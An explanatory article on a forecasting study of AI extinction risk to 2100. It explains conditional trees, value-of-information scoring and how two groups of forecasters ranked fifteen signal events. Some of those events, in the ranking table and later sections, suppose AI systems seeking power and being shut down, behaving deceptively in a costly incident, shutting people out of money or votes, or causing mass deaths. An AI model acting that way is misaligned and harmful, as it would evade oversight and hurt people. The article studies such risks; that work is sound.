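# Which events would most change forecasts of AI extinction: the conditional trees study and its rankings

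## The study, its forecasters and its trees

The conditional trees study is a forecasting project on the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that develops forecasting methods for high-stakes decisions, ran it from May 2022 to October 2023 and released the report in August 2024. One group of forecasters in the study put the risk at about 17% on average, and another put it at 0.25%. FRI wanted to know which events, years or decades before 2100, would lead people to change their estimates, and left open which estimate is right. Its researchers interviewed specialists in AI risk, turned the events they named into 75 forecasting questions, and asked two groups of forecasters to rate a small selection of the questions.

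In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) end every tree with the same "ultimate question": will AI cause the global human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100? AI must be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths, which includes any event that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the year before it. The definition comes from FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and is narrow. It excludes a disaster that left a million people alive, as well as a world in which AI systems took permanent control and most people lived on.

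### How a conditional tree works

A conditional tree starts from one forecast and splits it according to events that might happen first. Suppose a town's water engineer puts the chance that the reservoir runs dry by 2060 at 10%. She then considers an earlier event, three dry winters in a row before 2030. She thinks this 40% likely, and if it happened she would raise her forecast to 19%. The other branch follows by arithmetic, because the two have to average out to the forecast she started with:

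$$0.40 \times 19\% + 0.60 \times 4\% = 10\%$$

So without the dry winters, her forecast must fall to 4%. Each such event is a node. She can add a second node to the dry branch, such as whether the town's population grows by a third before 2040. If she gives that growth even odds, and forecasts 30% with it and 8% without it, the two again average to her 19% forecast for dry winters. If both events happen, her forecast is three times the one she began with, a multiple that McCaslin and colleagues call the relative risk.

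The tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of events whose probabilities depend on one another. FRI chose the simple form because AI experts may know little about statistics, and its interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes. An event can be a node without causing the final outcome. Dry winters empty reservoirs, but a rush to buy bottled water in the town's shops could also be a node if the engineer could learn something from it.

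### Why a forecast for 2100 needs nearer events

Forecasters have almost no chance of getting feedback on a forecast of extinction by 2100. The outcome will be known only in 2100, unless extinction happens sooner and leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. McCaslin and colleagues point out that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover horizons of up to two years. In one comparison of superforecasters (generalists with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

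By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

A question can be easy to check but have nothing to do with extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. It proposed conditional trees to find questions with some of each, and sketched a good tree and a bad one. The good tree begins with whether AI scores above 70% on a test of software engineering by 2030, goes on to whether the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2045, and ends with whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. If AI reaches that score, the chance of such growth rises from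 10% to 45%. The bad tree begins with whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, and its later forecasts are the same whether or not they win.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research drew attention to superforecasters, became chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, joined its core team along with Tegan McCaslin and Josh Rosenberg. When FRI announced its founding, its planned projects included "AI-risk conditional trees", which domain experts would help build.

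### The interviews

FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters one at a time, for about an hour each. The researchers had hoped to fill four groups, one for each combination of a high or low estimate of the risk and an early or late expected arrival of very advanced AI. They found their experts by snowball sampling, starting with names from their funders and their own contacts and then following referrals.

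The sample leaned toward high estimates. Thirteen of the 21 experts put extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median expert in the 2022 tournament had said 3%. FRI added the three superforecasters, all of whom were below 10%, so that low estimates would have some representation. McCaslin and colleagues don't claim that their interviewees represent AI experts in general, and they hardly needed a representative sample to collect good questions. But most of the nodes come from people who were already worried, many of them from work in AI safety or governance, which matters when interpreting the list.

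Each interview began with the interviewee's forecast on the ultimate question. Many hesitated to give one, even though most had spent a lot of time thinking about the subject. The interviewer then asked for events that would raise the forecast a lot and were at least 10% likely to happen by a first date. After some brainstorming, the interviewer read the list back. The interviewee picked the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new forecast of extinction assuming it had happened. They then moved on to a second and third date, usually tracing one path of increasingly strong signs of danger. If the initial forecast was very high, the interviewer might ask for events that would lower it.

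The default dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070. These soon proved a poor fit for people who expected AI to advance quickly, so the interviewers let people propose their own dates, and some first nodes were dated as early as 2026.

The 10% floor was meant to exclude events that would be alarming but will almost certainly not occur. Karger and colleagues had illustrated the problem with a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would transform anyone's view of nuclear extinction but, at odds below one in 100,000, is a poor event to watch for. A deadly naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely change the forecast. A good node lies somewhere between the two. In the interviews, a later node could meet the 10% floor assuming the earlier ones had happened, so a whole path could be much less likely than 10%.

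Even with the floor, interviewees leaned toward dramatic and improbable events. The interviewers asked how far each event would move the forecast but not how likely it was, which they later regretted. On average, the interviewees' nodes multiplied their extinction forecasts by 1.89. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions, though the hour-long interviews left no time to explain what that meant.

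### From an expert's words to a question

The events that experts described in interviews were seldom precise enough to forecast. A team of question writers at FRI gave each event exact criteria, so that nobody could later dispute whether it had happened. Forecasters call this step operationalization. The writers tried to keep the expert's meaning, and they also adjusted thresholds when a question looked almost sure to resolve one way.

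One expert, thinking of 2040, described companies that rely on AI for major decisions and cause damage on the scale of a big oil spill. These companies ignore feedback, so the damage goes on at a similar rate. The finished question has two parts, and both must come true by 2050:

1. By 2045, a company worth at least $1 billion, or with that much revenue, causes at least $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths, and a panel of experts concludes that this would not have happened without the AI systems the company used.
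2. Within the next five years, another event or series of events meets the same thresholds, with the same general type of damage.

The question reasonably uses a dollar figure to represent the oil spill. Its use of a second disaster to represent the companies' refusal to learn is looser, because a company could respond in earnest and still cause another accident, and the second disaster need not even involve the same company. Questions throughout the set lose some of the experts' meaning in this way, because worries about attitudes or competence are the hardest to measure. Where the question writers had no measurable substitute, they sometimes relied on a named person's judgment. One question resolves as yes if Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who has written on the danger of power-seeking AI, says he is at least 90% confident that an AI fitting his own definition of an advanced, planning, strategically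 aware system exists.

The total of 75 includes 15 entries that McCaslin and colleagues mark in their appendix as not completed, three of them because they were too similar to another entry.

### From 75 questions to 13 ratings

Rating a question carefully takes about 20 minutes, too long to expect anyone to rate all 75, so FRI filtered the questions first. Eight superforecasters made forecasts, spending about a minute on each question. To represent the experts, FRI used five teammates or collaborators who had spent a lot of time with people concerned about AI risk. These stand-ins ranked their ten best questions in each of three periods and gave quick forecasts on only those. The real experts later found the stand-ins' choices no more informative than other questions.

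The researchers wanted a varied set rather than just the top scorers. They chose questions that scored well with the superforecasters, the stand-ins or both, and questions that looked likely to narrow the disagreement between the two camps. They added two random questions from the bottom half as a check, and two popular AI questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for comparison. The final set had 13 questions, 11 of them from the interviews.

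Two groups rated these in the main survey of July 2023. One group was the eight skeptical superforecasters who had also made the snap forecasts. Seven hold the official superforecaster title from Good Judgment Inc., and the eighth has a comparable record. All eight put the chance of AI extinction below 1%. They knew the opposing case well because they had taken part in a long project run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the project brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger.

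The concerned experts were 11 specialists from that project's list of candidates, whom FRI's funder and the effective altruism community had recommended. All put the chance of extinction above 1%, and all but one put it at 5% or more. Because they had less time to give, each answered a random three or six of the 13 questions, so each question has answers from only four to six experts. When a reader questioned one of the experts' results, FRI warned against reading too much into any particular number.

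For every question, the raters gave the probability that the event would happen and their forecast of extinction if it did. As they answered, the survey checked that their numbers were consistent. For example, if someone gives an event a 40% chance, and extinction a 30% chance if it happens, their overall forecast of extinction must be at least 12%, so 10% would be too low. Forecasters often made this kind of mistake at first, and the survey prompted them to revise their answers.

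The superforecasters alone then took a supplementary survey. It covered eight more questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, along with two interview questions that the filter had removed.

| Round | Raters | Questions | Time or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 8 superforecasters | The full set of 75 | About 1 minute each |
| Filter | 5 stand-ins for experts | Their top 10 in each of three periods | Quick forecasts |
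| Main survey, July 2023 | 8 skeptical superforecasters | 11 interview questions, 2 platform questions | About 20 minutes each; 7 to 8 answers per question |
| Main survey, July 2023 | 11 concerned experts | A random 3 or 6 of the same 13 | 4 to 6 answers per question |
| Supplement | 7 skeptical superforecasters | 2 interview questions, 8 platform questions | Same procedure as the main survey |

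Only 13 of the 75 interview questions got a careful rating from anyone, and two of those have no expert ratings. Judging by the code letters that mark each interviewee's questions, the 13 come from nine of the 24 interviews, with three from a single person. At about three questions per interview, the three superforecasters would have proposed only about nine of the 75, so experts supplied most of the list, even though superforecasters did most of the rating. McCaslin and colleagues report that experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen on the slow work of judging questions.

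Every skeptic in the survey was a practised generalist, and every worried participant was a specialist. The survey therefore cannot show whether any difference in the events the two groups value comes from their view of the risk, their training, or their skill at forecasting.

Ratings of single nodes don't make a tree because they don't show how the nodes combine. Between February and May 2024, seven of the superforecasters worked through all 16 combinations of four high-scoring nodes. One node was a judgment by experts that small actors could one day make an extinction-level pathogen, and another was an AI disaster with more than a million deaths and a weak response. The group put the chance of both happening at 2.8%, and in that case would have raised its extinction forecast from 0.94% to 6.21%. If all four nodes came true, the forecast would rise 10.7-fold, and if none did, it would fall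 to about a third of its starting value. The starting forecast was higher than the main survey's 0.25% because two of the seven had since raised their own forecasts about fourfold. The experts never did this exercise, so the report's only full tree comes from the skeptical superforecasters.

Anyone can now add to these forecasts on Metaculus. Its *Conditional Trees* series (2024) opened on the day the report was released, with the ultimate question, four of the most informative nodes and four conditional pairs that link those nodes to the ultimate question. The series closes on 1 July 2100.

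## How the nodes were scored and how they ranked

FRI wanted events to score low if they would barely change a forecast, or if they were shocking but had almost no chance of happening. It calculated the scores from three of each rater's answers: the forecast of extinction, the chance of the event, and the forecast of extinction if the event happened.

As a formula, the relative risk is:

$$\text{relative risk}=\frac{P(U\mid c)}{P(U)}$$

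Here $P(U)$ is the forecast of extinction, $c$ is the event in the node, and $P(U\mid c)$ is the forecast if the event happens. A relative risk below 1 means the event would be reassuring. A node need not cause the outcome, so even a helpful event can have a relative risk above 1. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of new AI regulation in the United States, which might worry a forecaster because AI must have become alarming enough for the government to act.

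### From three forecasts to a score

Relative risk leaves out how likely the event is, and it covers only one of the two possible answers. A forecaster also learns something if the event doesn't happen. FRI had no need to ask for the forecast in that case, because the other three numbers determine it:

$$P(U\mid \neg c)=\frac{P(U)-P(c)\,P(U\mid c)}{1-P(c)}$$

This arithmetic lowered the water engineer's forecast to 4% when the dry winters didn't come. Answers failed the survey's consistency check if they would make the result negative.

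The value of information, or VOI, is the average distance that the forecast will move, counting both answers and weighting each by its probability:

$$\text{VOI}=P(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\neg c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U\mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new forecast $p$ from an old forecast $q$ is:

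$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The logarithms come from the log score, a common way of grading forecasts. It is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose a forecaster moves from 17% to 25.5%. The new forecast scores 0.41 better than the old one if extinction happens and 0.11 worse if it doesn't. Assuming that 25.5% is the right forecast, the gain has a 25.5% chance and the loss a 74.5% chance, so the average gain is about 0.023. This average gain is the divergence, so VOI is the improvement in log score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to the node.

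VOI on its own is hard to interpret, so FRI compared it with the most that any answer could teach the same person. Imagine an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause extinction. With probability $P(U)$ the forecast jumps to 100%, and otherwise it drops to zero. The VOI formula then gives:

$$H(U)=-P(U)\ln P(U)-\big(1-P(U)\big)\ln\big(1-P(U)\big)$$

This quantity is the entropy of $U$, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with. The informativeness score is VOI as a percentage of it:

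$$\text{informativeness score}=\frac{\text{VOI}}{H(U)}\times 100\%$$

A score of 10% means the forecaster expects learning the answer to remove a tenth of their uncertainty about extinction. FRI calls this measure "percent of max" and devised it after collecting the responses, so no rater could have aimed for a high score.

The division matters because the two groups start far apart. By the entropy formula, someone at 17% has about 26 times as much to learn as someone at 0.25%. Without the division, almost any node that moved the experts would have looked more valuable than the best node for the superforecasters.

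A question gets the lowest score, a VOI of zero, when its answer wouldn't change the forecast. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data from its earlier project, a skeptic with the alias Eve put the risk at 3%. She gave severe AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance and kept her forecast at 3% if they happened. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a more useful question for a forecaster who starts at 20%. She thinks the event is 35% likely and would raise her forecast to 28% if it happened, which implies lowering it to 15.7% if it didn't. That question scores 2.08%, and questions near that level ranked highly with the concerned group in the earlier project.

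The score doesn't depend on whether an event would raise or lower the forecast. In another of the study's examples, a forecaster starts with a forecast of 25%, gives an event a 20% chance of happening, and would lower the forecast to 6.2% if it did. That event scores about 5%.

### Two forecasters compared

The formula can give surprising results when one forecaster considers an unlikely, shocking event and another considers a likely, moderately worrying one. The unlikely event here is a real rating. It comes from one of the superforecasters, for the node in which AI systems keep large numbers of people from their money, the vote or other basic freedoms by 2030. As McCaslin and colleagues report, this person put extinction at 0.1% and the event at 0.5%, and would have moved to 10% if it happened. The other column is a made-up expert with the group's average forecast of 17%, its average chance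 of 46% for the node "no aligned AGI" and its average relative risk of 1.5. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities.)

| | Superforecaster, unlikely event | Expert, likely event |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forecast of extinction, $P(U)$ | 0.1% | 17% |
| Chance of the event, $P(c)$ | 0.5% | 46% |
| Forecast if it happens | 10% | 25.5% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.05% | 9.8% |
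| Divergence if it happens | 0.367 | 0.0229 |
| Divergence if it doesn't | 0.00015 | 0.0213 |
| VOI | 0.00198 | 0.0220 |
| Most that could be learned, $H(U)$ | 0.00791 | 0.456 |
| Informativeness score | 25% | 4.8% |

The expert's VOI is 11 times the superforecaster's, but the expert has 58 times as much to learn. As a share of what each could learn, the VOI of the superforecaster's unlikely event is about five times the expert's.

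This is because half of the superforecaster's extinction risk depends on the event, even though they are 99.5% sure it won't happen. Multiplying the 0.5% chance of the event by the 10% chance of extinction if it happens gives 0.05%, which is half of their entire extinction forecast. Learning whether the event will happen would therefore tell them a lot. For the expert, about 69% of the risk lies in futures where the event happens, but those futures are already 46% likely, so the event separates dangerous futures from safe ones much less sharply.

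About 92% of the superforecaster's VOI comes from the unlikely "yes", but by far the most likely result is that no such event happens by 2030 and the forecast falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The expert, by contrast, would learn a similar amount from either answer.

The relative risk of a likely event is also limited. Because the two branches must average out to the starting forecast, the relative risk can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of the event. An event with a 46% chance can raise a forecast at most 2.2-fold, while one with a 0.5% chance can raise it up to 200-fold. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts extinction at one in a million. That forecaster can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise the forecast to 0.1%.

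Even if extinction would be impossible without a certain event, that event scores only 9.8% for a superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the event at 46%. It would score 68% if the superforecaster gave it a 0.5% chance instead. A committed skeptic can therefore give the highest scores only to events they think improbable. The expert who puts the chance of extinction at 17% could give an equally decisive event with a 46% chance a score of 34%.

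A very low probability still lowers a node's score. If the superforecaster had put the event at 0.005% and kept the hundredfold increase, its score would have fallen from 25% to about 0.2%. But the score has no minimum probability like the 10% floor in the interviews, and the event that actually scored 25% was twenty times less likely than that floor.

Dividing by the maximum doesn't make the two groups' scores fully comparable. Suppose the superforecaster at 0.1% also gave an event a 46% chance and a relative risk of 1.5. The event would score 1.4% for them, compared with 4.8% for the expert who gave the same two answers. This gap is much smaller than the roughly 200-fold difference in raw VOI, but it means that an expert's 3% and a superforecaster's 3% don't represent updates of the same size. Comparing the groups' rankings of the nodes is therefore safer than comparing the percentages.

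### Why a high score need not change a decision

"Value of information" already had a different meaning in decision theory, where Ronald Howard gave the idea its classic treatment in 1966. There, the value of an answer is how much better a person can expect to do by learning it before acting. AI Alignment Forum's *Value of Information* similarly defines it as how much an answer allows a decision-maker to improve a decision. That depends on the available choices and the possible gains and losses from each, neither of which appears in FRI's formula. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, from a textbook for managers, concludes that information is worth nothing to someone who has already decided what to do.

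The water engineer's town shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose running dry would cost the town $20 million, and it can wait until after the winters to decide whether to build a pipeline that removes the danger. At the engineer's starting forecast of 10%, the expected loss is $2 million. After three dry winters, her forecast is 19% and the expected loss is $3.8 million. If the pipeline costs $4 million, the town shouldn't build it whether or not the winters are dry, so learning about them is worth nothing. If it costs $3 million, the town should build it after dry winters, which would save $0.8 million on average. Dry winters have a 40% chance, so the information is worth $320,000. The engineer's informativeness score for the winters is 9.2% at both prices.

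The two meanings coincide in one special case. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that seeking the most information is a form of seeking the most utility, given a suitable set of choices and a reasonable condition on the payoffs. A commentary with the same title explains that the choice is which probability distribution to report. A forecaster who only has to report a probability, and is rewarded only by the log score, would value an answer exactly as FRI's formula does. Bernardo was thinking of scientists who can't say in advance how their results will be useful, and a forecaster thinking about 2100 is in much the same position.

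McCaslin and colleagues think high-scoring questions will probably be more useful for decisions. That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, because an answer that changes nobody's beliefs can hardly change what they do. But a large change of belief can leave a decision the same. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration told Rosenberg and colleagues that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. Evidence that moved this person from one figure to the other would get a high score without changing the policy they favour. Conversely, a small change of belief could matter a great deal to someone close to a decision.

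### The fifteen nodes in order

The table gives each group's average informativeness score, with the average chance of the event and the average relative risk. The questions are in order of the superforecasters' scores, because the superforecasters rated all fifteen. The experts did not see two of the questions, which FRI added in the later survey. Two others, marked with an asterisk, come from forecasting platforms.

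| Node | By | Skeptics: score | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: relative risk | Experts: score | Experts: chance | Experts: relative risk |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI causes over a million deaths, weak response | 2050 | 6.34% | 6% | 23 | not asked | – | – |
| Administrative disempowerment: AI blocks many people's access to money, voting, movement, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 16% | 13 | 1.26% | 37% | 1.9 |
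| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 33% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 38% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon | 2030 | 1.37% | 39% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 25% | 0.8 |
| A top lab's AI behaved deceptively in a costly incident | 2030 | 0.98% | 32% | 3.2 | 0.85% | 66% | 1.1 |
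| AI enters nuclear weapons control, or worries nuclear experts | 2030 | 0.68% | 18% | 1.5 | not asked | – | – |
| High investment, hard alignment, political disinterest | 2070 | 0.54% | 38% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 19% | 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 0.37% | 34% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 46% | 1.5 |
| AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor* | 2030 | 0.27% | 43% | 1.1 | 0.15% | 57% | 0.8 |
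| AI does top executives' jobs, or research productivity passes its 1930 level | 2050 | 0.26% | 21% | 1.3 | 1.12% | 46% | 1.2 |
| Charitable giving collapses, or corruption or autocracy surges | 2050 | 0.26% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.25% | 43% | 0.9 |
| AI arms race with no clear leader | 2030 | 0.26% | 39% | 1.0 | 0.37% | 38% | 1.1 |
| A machine outscores human graduate students in a broad exam* | 2040 | 0.14% | 53% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 60% | 1.4 |
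| AI buys goods and services on its own | 2030 | 0.02% | 35% | 1.0 | 0.98% | 54% | 1.6 |

The superforecasters' top two nodes were large, visible harms, with mass deaths at 6.34% and administrative disempowerment at 3.55%. They scored every other node below 2%. The experts' top two nodes concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. "No aligned AGI" scored 14.71%, so the average expert expected the answer to settle about a seventh of their uncertainty. The second, at 10.19%, combines heavy spending on AI, agreement among specialists that alignment is very hard, and too little attention from politicians. The superforecasters gave these two nodes 0.37% and 0.54%.

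The two groups' rankings of the 13 questions they both rated are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.03 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). McCaslin and colleagues point to four near-reversals. The experts ranked "No aligned AGI" first and the exam against graduate students third, while the superforecasters ranked them seventh and twelfth. The superforecasters ranked extinction-level pathogens fourth and AI that buys things on its own last, while the experts ranked them twelfth and seventh.

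Only three questions reached the top half of both lists: administrative disempowerment, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and the combination of high investment and hard alignment. The experts never rated the superforecasters' top-ranked question, mass deaths with a weak response, so we don't know how they would have ranked it.

The scores don't match the other columns because FRI calculated a score for each person and then averaged the scores. Applying the same formula to the group's averages can give a very different result. In the mass-deaths row, for example, the average probability is 6% and the average relative risk is 23, but one person who thought the event 6% likely couldn't have a relative risk above about 17. The high average comes from people who thought the event was less than 6% likely.

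The made-up expert shows the same problem. Their answers match the experts' averages for "no aligned AGI", but they score 4.8%, whereas the experts' real average was 14.71%. One reason for such gaps is that a score grows faster than the update behind it. For example, suppose two experts both start at 17% and think the event 46% likely. One wouldn't change their forecast if it happened and scores zero, while the other would double theirs and scores 21%. Their average relative risk is 1.5, but their average score is nearly 11%. A high group score can therefore come from a few people whose forecasts depend heavily on whether the event happens.

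### Questions for 2030 and questions for later

The experts found later questions far more informative than near-term ones. Scores averaged 0.63% for questions that resolve by 2030 and 5.9% for those that resolve between 2040 and 2070. McCaslin and colleagues consider the difference real (p = .043), and it remained after removing any single question or respondent. The two alignment questions account for much of it, but the other later questions still average about 2%, about three times the average for questions that resolve by 2030.

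The experts gave the 2030 and later events similar chances on average, 42% and 44%, but the later events would change their forecasts more. The average relative risk was 1.2 for the 2030 questions and 1.8 for the later ones. Even the experts' best 2030 question, administrative disempowerment, would reduce their uncertainty by only 1.26% on average.

The superforecasters showed no such pattern. Their scores, excluding the two platform questions, averaged 1.2% for 2030 and 1.5% for later dates. McCaslin and colleagues don't consider this difference meaningful. Without the mass-deaths question, the later average would be about 0.6%, half the 2030 figure.

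One likely reason is that the two groups expect the decisive period at very different times. In the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. All eight superforecasters took part in that project, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its concerned group overlapped substantially with the experts who rated the nodes. A question about 2030 comes too early to settle much for people who expect this change around 2045, and questions about 2050 or 2070 come after it. All fifteen questions come well before the skeptics' median date.

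The experts' preference has a practical drawback. Their two most informative questions won't resolve until 2070, but the median concerned participant expected AI to have displaced humans by 2045.

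## Large-scale harm as a signal of extinction risk

Judging by the code letters in McCaslin and colleagues, the same interviewee proposed the skeptical superforecasters' two highest-scoring nodes, administrative disempowerment and mass deaths with a weak response. That person's third suggestion, that no aligned AGI exists by 2070, became the experts' top node.

Concrete harms came up in 10 of the 21 expert interviews and in all three superforecaster interviews. Two other nodes from the interviews concern engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, though either could resolve as yes without anyone being harmed.

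### Shutting people out of money, votes and movement

The interviewee called the first event a "warning shot", the term in AI risk discussions for a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that could alert society to the danger. AI would take away many people's control over their own lives in some important area of administration, for example by blacklisting them. The harm would be significant and the response insufficient, such as a poor workaround or security measures that are only for show.

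The finished question, on administrative disempowerment, resolves as yes if any one of five things happens by 2030. McCaslin and colleagues gave forecasters real figures for comparison for four of the five.

| What AI systems do in one country | Threshold | Minimum duration | Figures given for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block access to money | 1% of the population, or domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP | 1 year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020; Chinese banks froze over $5 billion for at least nine months in 2022 |
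| Stop people voting in a liberal democracy | 5% of voting-age citizens | One national election | Disenfranchised felons are about 2.5% of the US voting-age population |
| Restrict travel or movement | More than 3% of residents | 3 months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of the population | 3 months | None |
| Legally restrict housing or employment | More than 5% of citizens | 1 year | About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry |

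Some of these thresholds are not far above what banks and governments already do. The UK had about 67 million people in 2020, so 800,000 accounts would be about 1.2% of the population if each belonged to a different person, though the freezes would also have to last a year to count. The Chinese case involved only roughly a twentieth of the required sum.

The new element would be that AI systems were responsible, but the criteria don't require the AI to escape human control. If a government used AI to enforce a travel ban on 4% of its residents, the question would resolve as yes even though the AI had worked as intended. One rater could therefore see the event as a sign that humans are losing control of AI, while another could see it as ordinary repression carried out with better technology.

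The minimum durations also mean that an event must start early enough to last the required time before the question's deadline. In the public version, the deadline is the start of 2030, so a year-long freeze would have to begin by the end of 2028.

The question writers left out the interviewee's last condition, that the response be insufficient. The duration requirements preserve a little of it, because the problem has to go unsolved for months. But the question could still resolve as yes in a country that later refunded everyone and passed strict laws on automated decisions. The interviewee had described a more worrying event, in which society fails to learn from the harm.

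Administrative disempowerment had the highest score of any 2030 question in both groups, although the superforecasters' score depends heavily on one rater. The experts thought the event more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did (37% versus 16%) but would raise their extinction forecasts less if it happened, with an average relative risk of 1.9 versus 13.

### A million deaths and an ineffective response

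The same interviewee's second event was that powerful AI systems control many things in the physical world, with lethal consequences, and that policymakers respond inadequately to clear harm. The examples included a war caused by AI and the loss of human control over military systems. This time the question writers kept the response. All three of these conditions must hold by 2050:

1. AI systems cause more than a million deaths, in a single incident or in related incidents within a year.
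2. A panel of experts finds that no human with even nominal control over the AI's relevant decisions intended the deaths.
3. Within two years, a panel finds that the world's response has lowered the probability of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%.

The second condition excludes cases where a terrorist or an army uses AI to kill on purpose. The third sets a very low bar for an effective response. If a repeat had a 20% chance, a response that lowered it to 18% would be enough for the question to resolve as no. This assumes that the 10% is a proportion. If it means percentage points, no response could be enough when the chance of a repeat started below 10%.

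The node therefore combines a technical failure with an institutional one. The superforecasters gave this combination only a 6% chance, but it still got their highest score. One forecaster's strong opinion again raised the score a lot.

The institutional response may matter a great deal to skeptics. McCaslin and colleagues report that skeptics tend to see alignment as a technical problem like others humanity has solved, and expect workable solutions to arrive when needed. If the world barely reduced the danger after a million deaths, that would be strong evidence against this expectation. This explanation for the node's high score is an inference, because the raters didn't forecast the effects of the deaths and the response separately.

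The experts never rated this node, probably because of how FRI filtered the questions. FRI ranked questions by the median of the superforecasters' snap forecasts, so a question was unlikely to pass if one person found it extremely informative but most others didn't.

The public version on Metaculus usefully takes the deaths as given and asks only whether the response would be insufficient. In October 2025 the forecast was 80%, according to the page for *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), the site's version of the ultimate question, which itself stood at 2% with 76 forecasters. If the superforecasters agreed with the 80% figure, their 6% for the whole node would imply a 7.5% chance of the deaths alone. Most of their doubt would then be about whether AI ever kills so many people by accident, rather than about the response.

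Other interviewees proposed similar events on a much smaller scale. One question sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths in a year by 2070. Another requires an event that kills at least 200 people or does $2 billion of damage by 2040, followed by a second such event at least two years later. Neither question reached the careful ratings, so we can't tell from the study how much of the top score comes from the size of the disaster.

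### Pathogens that could cause extinction

The node on extinction-level pathogens came from a different interviewee, whose event had two parts: that it is physically possible to create a virus capable of causing extinction, and that small actors can get the technology to do it. The finished question is about expert opinion. It resolves as yes if, by 2030, a panel of experts in virology and synthetic biology holds two views:

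1. At least 60% agree that it is possible, or will probably be possible within 70 years, to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction.
2. At least 30% agree that someone could probably produce such a pathogen for less than $5 million within 70 years.

The interviewee had described technology that small actors could use by 2030. But the panel could agree in 2030 about a pathogen that nobody could make until the 2090s, and up to 70% of its members could reject the $5 million figure.

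The criteria don't mention AI, but they relate to the ultimate question because FRI's definition of AI-caused extinction is broad enough to include a pandemic that depended on AI's help. An AI system might design the pathogen for its own purposes, or help a terrorist group that couldn't have caused the pandemic alone.

Superforecasters gave the node a 39% chance, and it scored 1.37% with them. It scored only 0.18% with the experts, who gave it a 25% chance. No superforecaster's score went above 5.2%, but McCaslin and colleagues found that the superforecasters agreed more on the value of this question than on that of any other 2030 question.

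McCaslin and colleagues suggest that this node did well with the superforecasters partly because it describes conditions that would make a disaster possible and leaves out whether any person or AI system would want to cause one. Forecasters disagree about such motives or think them improbable, so questions that include them tend to get lower probabilities. The superforecasters rated this node the third most likely of the 2030 questions.

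The rest of the explanation is inference, because McCaslin and colleagues don't give the raters' own reasons. The ultimate question requires that fewer than 5,000 people survive, and a skeptic may doubt that anything could kill almost everyone, including people in remote places. That objection would be weaker if most of a panel of virologists thought a pathogen could do it. A superforecaster with the group's average answers would start with a forecast of 0.25%, then raise it to about 0.48% if the panel agreed or lower it to about 0.11% if it didn't. About three-quarters of this person's extinction risk would lie in futures where the panel agrees. The real ratings were less decisive than this hypothetical forecaster's answers, which would score 3.6%.

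The experts may think more about AI systems that pursue aims of their own. Of the 21 experts FRI interviewed, 15 named signs directly related to alignment as the best warnings. To someone who expects a misaligned system to be far more capable than people, the price of a pathogen may matter little, because the system could find some other way. Or the experts may have already taken such pathogens for granted and so had little to learn. But they gave a lower probability than the superforecasters did that the panel would agree, so this second explanation works only if they expected virologists to be slow to acknowledge such pathogens.

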